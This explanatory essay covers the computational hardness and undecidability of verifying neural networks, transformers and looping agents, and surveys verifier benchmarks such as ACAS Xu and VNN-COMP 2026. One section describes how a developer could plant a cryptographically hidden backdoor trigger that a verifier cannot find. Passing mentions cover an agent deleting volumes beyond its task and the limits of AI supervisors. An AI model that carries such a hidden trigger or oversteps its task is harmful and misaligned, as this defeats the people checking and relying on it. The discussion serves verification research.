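A verifier that works from a network's weights can find a trigger that no feasible number of test queries would find. If a complete verifier finishes, it either finds a trigger in the region being checked or proves that the region contains none. Whether it can finish depends on the system and the property. Some combinations are undecidable, and others are decidable but NP-hard or worse.

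### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to computer programs in general. It states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*). A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never deletes a backup" is both semantic and non-trivial. The theorem does not cover a structural property such as "has at most 100 states", because anyone can check it by reading the program's description (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

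To prove this, we start with any program and an input for it, and write a second program that simulates the first on that input and deletes a backup if the simulation finishes. The second program deletes a backup exactly when the first one halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program deletes backups could therefore always tell whether a program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

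Melo and colleagues also give a more direct version. Suppose a verifier were right about every AI system. An opponent could build a system that runs a copy of the verifier on the system's own code, then misbehaves if the verifier labels it safe and behaves well if the verifier labels it unsafe. The verifier would therefore be wrong about that system.

Both arguments rule out a single algorithm that is right about every program, but they don't show that any particular program is unverifiable. For example, we can prove in one line that a program that only prints one word and then stops deletes no backups.

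The arguments also depend on programs that might run forever. An ordinary feedforward network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If its input has L bits, a verifier could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs, so every question about its outputs is decidable as long as a computer can check each output. This is little help in practice because there are usually too many inputs to try. Bollig's toy network has only two inputs, but if each is a 32-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and checking a billion per second would take 585 years. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels.

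For a ReLU network, it is better to split the problem into cases, which also works when the inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. Each hidden unit is either off, meaning it outputs zero, or on. A network with 20 hidden units has at most 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of on and off. Within each combination the network is a linear function, and standard algorithms can quickly determine whether a linear function can exceed a given value. The procedure always finishes, but each extra unit can double the work.

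### Why a single pass is already hard

Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth in every case, because verifying even a shallow ReLU network is as hard as 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

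Soltanalian (2026) translates formulas into networks in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes four hidden units. Three of them together add 1/3 to the output for each true part of the clause. The fourth subtracts 1/3 if two parts are true and 2/3 if all three are, so a true clause always adds exactly 1/3 and a false clause adds nothing. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher output than inputs of 0 and 1 can, because rounding them never lowers the output.

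With *m* clauses, the output can reach *m*/3 only if some assignment makes all of them true. A complete verifier that checks whether the output always stays below *m*/3 must therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, so verifying such networks is NP-hard.

Anyone can check a bad input by running the network on it, but there may be no short proof that none exists. Deciding whether a network has no bad inputs is the complement of deciding whether it has one, and is coNP-complete.

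### Running a small network over and over

Some systems apply the same network many times, for example a controller that reads its sensors and adjusts a motor every tenth of a second. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study the simplest case, a network that takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four more, which become its next input. No hidden layer has more than four units. The question is whether any point in a given starting region ever leads into a given target region.

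The difficulty depends on the step limit and on how the user writes it, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A limit of a million steps takes a million strokes in unary notation but only 20 digits in binary. With 100 binary digits, the user can set a limit of about 10³⁰ steps.

- With the limit in unary, the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed starting point means simulating the steps, and the question is already as long as the simulation.
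- With the limit in binary, it is NEXP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems that is only a conjecture (P ≠ NP).
- With no limit, it is undecidable.

The network gets this power by simulating a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. Bournez and colleagues have to store the tape in a few numbers, so they use base-4 fractions, writing each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Ordinary binary fractions wouldn't work because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number but different tapes.

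A number that starts with the digit 1 now lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and one that starts with 3 lies between 0.75 and 1. A ReLU network can compute only continuous functions, so it cannot jump from one answer to another at a single point, but it can change its answer gradually across the gap between 0.5 and 0.75. To move past a symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the leading digit, so in base 4, 0.313 becomes 3.13 and then 0.13. To put a symbol back, it adds the digit and divides by 4. One of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the head, another holds the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and a third is scratch space.

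The fourth number solves a problem specific to verification. A verifier's starting region is a solid box, and almost none of the points in it encode a tape. A point that doesn't encode one could reach the target by accident and give a false answer. The network therefore checks each leading digit before using it. If the digit isn't valid, the fourth number rises above zero and stays there. The target region includes only points where the fourth number is still zero, so the network reaches the target exactly when the Turing machine accepts.

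The construction also works for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. This gives a single network of width 4 with fixed weights for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the network will reach the target. Fixing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee decidability if the network can run indefinitely.

The result depends on exact arithmetic. Every move along the tape multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one billionth grows to about 1 after 15 moves. Real hardware has finite precision, which makes the problem decidable. If each of the four numbers had 32 bits, the system would have at most 2¹²⁸ possible states and would eventually repeat one, at which point a verifier could stop. Reaching that point could take up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, steps.

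Narrowness alone doesn't make verification easy either. Verification has a fast algorithm at width 1, is an open problem at width 2, and is NP-complete at width 4 even for a single pass through a deep network. With any of the common smooth units in place of ReLUs, an approximate version of the problem is still NP-complete at width 6. Limiting how much the network stretches distances might help. The tape simulation has to stretch them fourfold at every move, and Bournez and colleagues believe that networks that never stretch distances escape the two harder levels, though they haven't proved it.

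### Transformers

These results don't cover transformers, the networks used as language models. A transformer processes text using attention, which lets each position in the text gather information from the others. Attention first scores how relevant each of the other positions is. Real language models use softmax attention, which takes an average over all positions, weighted by these scores. Theorists often study simpler versions, such as hardmax attention, which averages only over the positions with the highest score, and unique hard attention, which picks one of those positions.

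The basic question is whether any input text makes the model give a particular output, such as a command to delete a volume. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that this is undecidable for transformers with hardmax attention, unbounded precision and texts of any length. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits per value can grow only logarithmically with the text's length. Their proof doesn't cover softmax attention.

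Fixing the number of bits makes the question decidable for both softmax and hardmax attention. If the model also uses a periodic positional encoding, as many do, the problem is in NEXP. With arbitrary positional encodings, it is NEXP-hard. Limiting the length of the text also makes the question decidable, for every kind of attention. For the hardmax model, the problem is then NP-complete or NEXP-complete, again depending on whether the limit is written in unary or binary.

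Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) find in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that the question is EXPSPACE-complete for unique hard attention, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. EXPSPACE contains NEXP and is probably larger. Under standard assumptions, solving an EXPSPACE-complete problem takes doubly exponential time. The hardness holds even with a fixed number of bits per value.

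The proof uses texts whose parts are numbered. A small transformer can check that a text has the form 0000a#0001b#0010c and so on, with no number missing and every pair of neighbouring letters permitted. With N-digit binary numbers, the list has 2ᴺ entries, enough to serve as a very long tape for a Turing machine. A text can then record the machine's whole computation, and the shortest text that the transformer accepts may be around 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols long, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10, ignoring constants.

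A real model's context window limits how much text it can process, so the results for limited length apply. But with a window of a million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are still 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts that fill the window.

| System | Assumptions | Finding whether a bad input exists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network of width 4, one pass | exact arithmetic | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
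| Same, iterated | limit in unary | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Same, iterated | limit in binary | NEXP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Same, iterated | no limit | undecidable | Bournez and colleagues |
| Transformer, hardmax | unbounded or logarithmic precision | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer, hardmax | limited text length | NP- or NEXP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
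| Transformer, softmax or hardmax | fixed precision, repeating position marks | at most NEXP | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer | fixed precision, any position marks | decidable, at least NEXP-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer, unique hard attention | fixed precision, any text length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

### An agent that runs in a loop

A coding agent is closer to the iterated network than to a single pass. Its model reads the conversation, calls a tool, receives the result and runs again. The files the agent writes and later rereads act as a tape. With unlimited steps and storage, such an agent could carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply to it as it does to programs.

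Real agents have limits on both. If the operator stops a session after 1,000 calls to the model, the session amounts to one pass through a network 1,000 times as deep, apart from whatever the tools contribute. Whether the agent can delete a backup is then decidable in principle. But a server with 10 gigabytes of storage has 2 to the power 80 billion possible states, so nobody could settle the question by listing them.

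Tools can also make verification undecidable again. An agent that downloads and runs a script will delete a backup if the script does. To cover every possible script, a verifier would have to decide whether an arbitrary program deletes a backup, which Rice's theorem shows no algorithm can do. A time limit on each tool call avoids this problem because every script then either finishes or stops at the limit. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend that every AI system be guaranteed to halt.

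### Counting the regions

If a network has few inputs, far fewer than all the combinations of on and off need to be tried. The possible inputs to a two-input network are points on a plane, and each unit in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a straight line. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, so Bollig's three hidden units produce at most seven of the eight conceivable combinations. With *n* units and *d* inputs, the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ.

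A second hidden layer divides each of these regions again, into up to about nᵈ pieces. A network with *l* layers, the last of which only adds up the results, therefore has up to about n⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ᵈ regions. The verifier lists them all and checks the property in each one, where the network is linear. For *n* = 50, *l* = 3 and *d* = 5, there are up to about 50¹⁰ regions, or 10¹⁷. Checking that many at a billion per second takes about three years. If the network also had five outputs and ran ten times in a row, each time on its previous output, the bound would rise to about 10¹⁷⁰.

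Doubling the width in this example multiplies the bound by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ideally, the number of inputs *d* would affect only a constant factor, so doubling the width would multiply the running time by, say, eight for any *d*. An algorithm with this behavior is known for at least one property, whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. The number of steps it takes is (*d* + 1)ᵈ times a fixed power of the width. The first factor is 7,776 when *d* = 5.

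Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. This means there is probably no method in which the number of inputs affects only a constant factor in the running time. Such a method would imply a similar one for finding *k* points in a graph that are all connected to one another, with *k* affecting only a constant factor, and nobody has found one. With more layers, the output problem moves to higher and presumably harder levels of the W-hierarchy. It is also NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

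Froese and colleagues showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the exponent of any method's running time must grow in proportion to *d* for a fixed number of layers. Listing the regions would then be essentially the best possible approach. This result appears in the version of their paper dated 3 September 2026, less than eight weeks before two AI companies showed the hypothesis to be false.

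### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. Researchers have used this hypothesis to calculate how slow the best algorithms for many other problems must be, which can't be determined from NP-hardness alone.

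On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that runs faster than this limit allows. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time has an exponent of about *n* log log *n* / √log *n*, which falls below any fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows. Anthropic published *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer can check.

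The improvement is real but grows extremely slowly with input size. With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constant, the new exponent for a million variables would still be 97% of the old one. The actual algorithm does worse. Using OpenAI's own parameters, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so the refutation doesn't make any existing verification problem easier to solve.

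Results that assumed the hypothesis lose their support, including the claim by Froese and colleagues that region enumeration is essentially optimal. The claim may still be true, but the proof that relied on the hypothesis no longer establishes it.

The other results in this area still hold. NP-hardness never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it rules out a fast general method as long as P ≠ NP. W-hardness is also a proved relation between problems, but drawing practical conclusions from it requires assuming that the clique problem has no method of the desired kind. That assumption follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is no longer a reason to believe it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, now uses the assumption directly to recover other lower bounds. The undecidability results don't depend on any unproved assumptions.

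Theorists began looking for replacements within days. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times such as 2 to the power s⁰·⁹⁹ for formulas of size *s*. The new algorithms don't contradict it, and many old bounds still hold under it with a very small loss in the exponent. Soltanalian's translation needs only four hidden units per clause, so if the hypothesis holds, no complete verifier could handle every network with N hidden units in 2 to the power N⁰·⁹⁹ steps.

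The bound by Froese and colleagues concerns the number of inputs rather than the size of the network, so it needs a different replacement hypothesis. Molter describes another proposal by Szeider, which is to assume directly that no much faster algorithm exists for a certain grid version of the clique problem. This would restore the old lower bound for finding cliques. Froese and colleagues built their networks from a clique problem, with a number of inputs proportional to the size of the clique, so their bound should return as well. But the proposal is only weeks old, and the hypothesis it would replace had lasted 27 years.

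### From hard problems to "alignment cannot be verified"

Several papers have used such results to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. An early example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), used Turing's result to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether an AI system will harm people. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines NP-hardness for feedforward networks with undecidability for more powerful systems, and concludes that formal certification over open-ended inputs is impossible.

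Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, draws the most sweeping conclusion, that society will demand ever lower error rates as AI systems become more capable, while the computation needed to verify them grows exponentially. Because the verification problem is coNP-complete, Yao argues, checking a powerful system could take longer than the age of the universe. Developers would then have to limit capability, accept a risk they can't verify, or find safety methods that don't rely on verification.

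*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the same hardness results more cautiously, as one argument among several. Großmann accepts that the results concern worst cases and that particular systems may be easy to verify, but argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for general guarantees because they must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

This reply confuses the worst case over inputs with the worst case over networks. A safety guarantee for one network has to cover every input, including the rare ones. According to the hardness results, any fast method fails on some network, but a developer who wants to verify one network only needs a method that works on that network. Bollig's second toy network, for example, took only a little algebra to settle.

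Gumbau Mezquita anticipates part of this objection, accepting that the properties of a fixed, finite system at a given moment are decidable, though deciding them may take an enormous amount of computation. But an AI system with general intelligence would rewrite itself, and no algorithm can tell for every such system whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. Using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because someone would have to verify the supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification.

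Rice's theorem also applies to changes to the system, so no algorithm can judge the safety of every possible change. As before, this leaves a gap, because a developer can let the system adopt only changes that come with a proof of safety. The system would miss some harmless improvements that nobody managed to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably regards this kind of restriction as a sacrifice of generality, but the restricted system may still be very capable.

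Melo and colleagues argue that developers can design AI systems to have a given property, though they accept that no one can verify an arbitrary system after the fact. A developer can start from components proved to have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems that have the property by construction. In their simplest example, a judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the network's weights are.

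### Are hard networks rare?

The worst case would matter little if networks that are hard to verify were rare. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, is useful in practice for a similar reason, since it takes exponential time on some carefully constructed problems but almost always runs fast. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why in 2004 by showing that a little random noise in the numbers destroys the structure that makes those problems hard. Training a neural network is also a noisy process, so one might hope that hard networks are rare too.

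Soltanalian proved that exact verification remains hard even when a little random noise is added to a network's weights. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. No sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time, on average over the noise, for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

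The proof starts from formulas that either can be fully satisfied or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. For 600 clauses, the translated network has a maximum output of 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, and the verifier has to decide whether the output ever exceeds 190. The noise shifts the output by at most about 5.4 on average, which is less than the gap of 10 on either side of 190. The chance that it changes the correct answer is below e⁻⁷⁵. Both the gap and the total noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so noise is no more likely to change the answer for larger networks.

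This removes one reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that it does. An adversary still chose the starting network, and training might produce networks whose structure makes them much easier to verify. Bournez and colleagues likewise say that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. Existing verifiers do settle many questions about small trained networks, though their success varies widely between benchmarks.

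Anyone can translate a formula into a network, so a dishonest developer could use the method to hide bad behavior from a verifier. The developer could take a 600-digit number that nobody knows how to factor, write a formula whose only solutions are its factors, and build the resulting network into a larger one so that it misbehaves only when the input contains those factors. Finding the bad input would require factoring the number. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but an "unknown" from a verifier is a reason for suspicion when the developer isn't trusted.

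A customer could respond by refusing any system that the developer hasn't made easy to verify, as Melo and colleagues would recommend. How much this would limit the system depends on its job. The PocketOS agent didn't need to delete volumes to fix a credential, so a filter that blocked every deletion would hardly have limited it. But an agent that manages a company's storage has to delete things every day. Its judge program would have to distinguish an expired backup from one that somebody still needs, and the developer would again face the problem of writing the specification.

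## How do neural network verifiers work, and how large a network can they handle?

Exact verification is NP-hard, but the time a verifier needs for a particular trained network depends mostly on how tightly it can bound the network's output before splitting the problem into cases.

### Bounds and splits

For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = r(x) + r(−x), where r(z) is again the larger of z and zero. The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, finds the lowest and highest values that each part can take. Both r(x) and r(−x) lie between 0 and 1, so this gives an upper bound of 2 for y, which is too loose to prove the claim.

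Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it. For negative x, r(x) is 0 and r(−x) is at most 1. For positive x, r(x) is at most 1 and r(−x) is 0. So y is at most 1 in each half, and the claim holds.

Verifiers split on undecided units, which some inputs in the region turn on and others turn off. With k undecided units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations to check. Both units in the example were undecided, but splitting on one also decided the other, which left two cases instead of four. Verifiers need such reductions to finish on a network with 300 units, because if all of them were undecided, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

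### Linear bounds

Interval arithmetic gave a loose bound because it allowed x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Linear bound propagation, whose best-known version is CROWN (2018), keeps track of how units depend on the same input by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines. If an undecided unit's input z lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), then r(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the values of r at l and u, and at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

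In the example, r(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and r(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so the claim holds without splitting. In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the output and substitutes linear bounds like these layer by layer until the output's bound depends only on the inputs.

The lower bound depends on the slope α. If both units get the same slope, y is at least αx − αx = 0, which is exact. If the first gets slope 1 and the second slope 0, the bound is y ≥ x, which only shows that y is at least −1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bounds.

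Some claims still can't be proved without splitting the input range. The output y = r(x) − r(x − 0.5) is zero for negative x, rises to 0.5, and then stays there. The best choice of slopes proves only that y ≤ 0.75, which is too loose to show that y never exceeds 0.6. Splitting the range at x = 0 proves it. In the left half, both units are off, so y is 0. In the right half, the first unit equals x and the second is at least x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5.

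Looser bounds would have required more splits. Interval arithmetic needs at least five pieces to prove the same claim, and 50 to prove that y never exceeds 0.51. Linear bounds need two pieces for either claim. The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs, since cutting a five-input region into 50 slices along each input produces about 312 million boxes.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

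A modern verifier usually begins by searching for a counterexample, starting from random inputs and changing them in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the property. If this search fails, the verifier computes bounds on the output over the whole input region. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region or an undecided unit, then repeats both steps for every case that remains unsettled.

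Each case requires the same matrix multiplications with different numbers, so a verifier can use a graphics processor (GPU) to bound many cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds the conditions from earlier splits into the linear bounds, so it doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier's developers also found a way to cut off the parts of a case that the bounds have already settled. On one group of control problems, this more than halved both the size of the problem and the running time.

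In the worst case, each undecided unit doubles the work, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more. Tighter bounds can remove far more than ten undecided units, so most research on verifiers is about bounds and choosing where to split.

### Aircraft collision avoidance, 2017 to 2026

The longest record of progress comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters (its trained weights). Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, which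 are a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One is that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The verifier extends the simplex method by letting a ReLU unit temporarily have the wrong output and then repairing it. Only after five repairs does it split the unit into two cases, active and inactive. For the first property, it made about 37,000 splits per network, compared with a theoretical 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The 41 networks it settled still took four and a half days in total.

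The same properties are now a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports times for every tool, including PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 110 hours for 41, no answer for 4 | about 73 seconds for all 45 |
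| 5 | 1 | 5.4 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | 50 hours | 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | 1 | no answer | 1.8 seconds (violated) |
| 8 | 1 | 11 hours (violated) | 1.4 seconds (violated) |
| 9 | 1 | 28 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |

The 2026 times exclude a few seconds of start-up. For property 6, the improvement is about 17,500-fold. Some of the improvement comes from better hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU and 32 virtual processors. Developers have also had years to tune their tools to these particular networks, so a new network of the same size might take longer.

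Much of the gain comes from better bounds, but splitting is still necessary. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that uses linear bounds and never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 cases in which an ACAS Xu property holds. PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved all 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47 cases.

A counterexample can also mean that the property was badly chosen. Property 2 says that when the other aircraft is distant and slow, "no conflict" must never be the network's worst-rated advisory. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated this property. The violations turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. Someone had to judge each such result, and the table doesn't include the time that took.

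### The same system in simulation

Before the networks existed, engineers tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues don't say what these cost. If the system had no failures in that many encounters, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than two per million, provided that real encounters resemble the simulated ones. The engineers regarded this testing as exhaustive for the table. A network also gives advice for all the inputs between the simulated ones, so the same testing can't rule out faults there.

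The proofs cover those inputs and now take a few minutes of computing in total. However, each property concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment, whereas a simulated encounter follows two aircraft until they pass each other or collide. Katz and colleagues left for later work a proof that following the advice avoids collisions.

That question requires closed-loop verification, which analyses the network together with the aircraft's motion over many steps. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the networks that had satisfied most of the ten properties were unsafe when used as a controller. Testing and proof also found some of the same faults. For example, the counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that engineers had already seen in simulations.

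### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools on 553 networks and 3,618 instances. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit. The average time limit ranged from 20 seconds to an hour, depending on the benchmark. The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and ten of the tools ran on a machine with a GPU. A correct proof or counterexample earned ten points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero. The organisers rescaled the scores so that every benchmark counted equally.

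α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 in the regular track. It solved 3,164 of that track's 3,373 instances, or 94%, and all 245 in the extended track. The overall share is flattering, because nearly a third of the regular instances come from a single benchmark of very small networks. The results by benchmark are more informative. α,β-CROWN solved everything in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks and more than 90% in another five, but in the remaining six it solved between 62% and 89%.

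The tool vibecheck came second, scoring 2,278.6 points and solving 3,108 regular instances without a wrong answer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8. Their older tool nnenum, which Bak described in a 2021 paper, came eleventh.

This result shows that experts with a coding agent can now build a leading verifier quickly. It is weaker evidence of new methods, because Vibecheck combines published techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope adjustment, with a GPU solver for splitting that its developers describe as "maybe new". The developers also knew from earlier competitions which benchmarks to expect.

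Some of the tools' answers were unreliable. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Other errors may have gone unnoticed. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties of two vision transformers hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "holds" every time would have been hard to detect. ACT may be right, but its result is therefore only weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

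### Why parameter count misleads

The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
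| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

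α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16 but left more than a third of the vision transformers' properties unsettled, even though VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. The time limits differ, and the designers of the transformer benchmark deliberately made it hard by removing the images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. The networks and properties also differ in ways that matter more than size.

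The input region determines how many units are undecided. A unit that computes r(5x − 2) is always on if x lies between 0.9 and 1, and undecided if x can be anything between 0 and 1. In some of the VGG16 properties, only one pixel can change, which can leave nearly all of the network's units decided. On a single ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice stays the same when each input moves by up to 0.01 from a given point. That proof took six seconds, and the proof for changes of up to 0.1 around the same point took four hours.

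The number of inputs also matters. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the plane of possible inputs into small pieces. Many of their weights are also zero.

A difficult property can make a tiny network hard to verify. The drone benchmark has only 275 parameters, but the verifier must prove that the controller brings the drone back to a stable state from anywhere in a region. That proof involves the controller, a model of the drone's motion and a mathematical measure of stability. Only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of the drone properties, whereas four tools each proved at least 15 of the 18 properties for VGG16, a much larger network.

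Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through exponentials. A ReLU unit is exactly linear after a split, so its bound has no error. The functions in attention remain curved after a split, so a verifier can reduce the error in their bounds by splitting further but never remove it.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that decided units become undecided while every output stays the same. Its 120 instances also include some of the original networks. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120, but PyRAT solved only 78%.

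How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the verifier left 5% unsettled. For classifiers trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, widening the network raised the unsettled share from 6.6% to 14.3%. For those trained to tolerate 8/255, widening made no difference, and only 1.3% remained unsettled even though the verifier had to cover a larger range of inputs.

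The networks trained for the larger region classified about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for the others. A developer can therefore make a network easier to verify by accepting lower accuracy, and a comparison of verification effort is incomplete unless it includes accuracy.

### The distance to a frontier language model

The vision transformers are the networks in the competition most similar to a language model. Their designers deliberately made them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and the models classify only about 60% of images correctly. The designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard transformer operation, with a simpler one.

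Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion parameters would be about 14 million times as large as a vision transformer for which a proof takes 100 seconds. If verification time grew only in proportion to size, a proof for the larger model would take about 45 years on one GPU, or less than two days on 10,000 of them. A large developer could afford that for an important property.

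The real growth is probably much steeper, because a verifier bounds each layer using its bounds for the layers before, so errors build up with depth. If, for example, each layer doubled the error, three layers would multiply it by eight and 60 layers by about 10¹⁸. Bounds that loose would be useless, and the verifier would have to make up for them by splitting. The actual rate depends on the network and the method.

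The inputs also differ. Each transformer property covers the images that differ from one given image by at most 1/255 in each of 3,072 values, while a requirement that an agent never delete a backup has to cover every conversation and file the agent might read. A small change to the numbers that represent a text doesn't correspond to a small change in the text, because replacing one word with another changes those numbers by a large amount.

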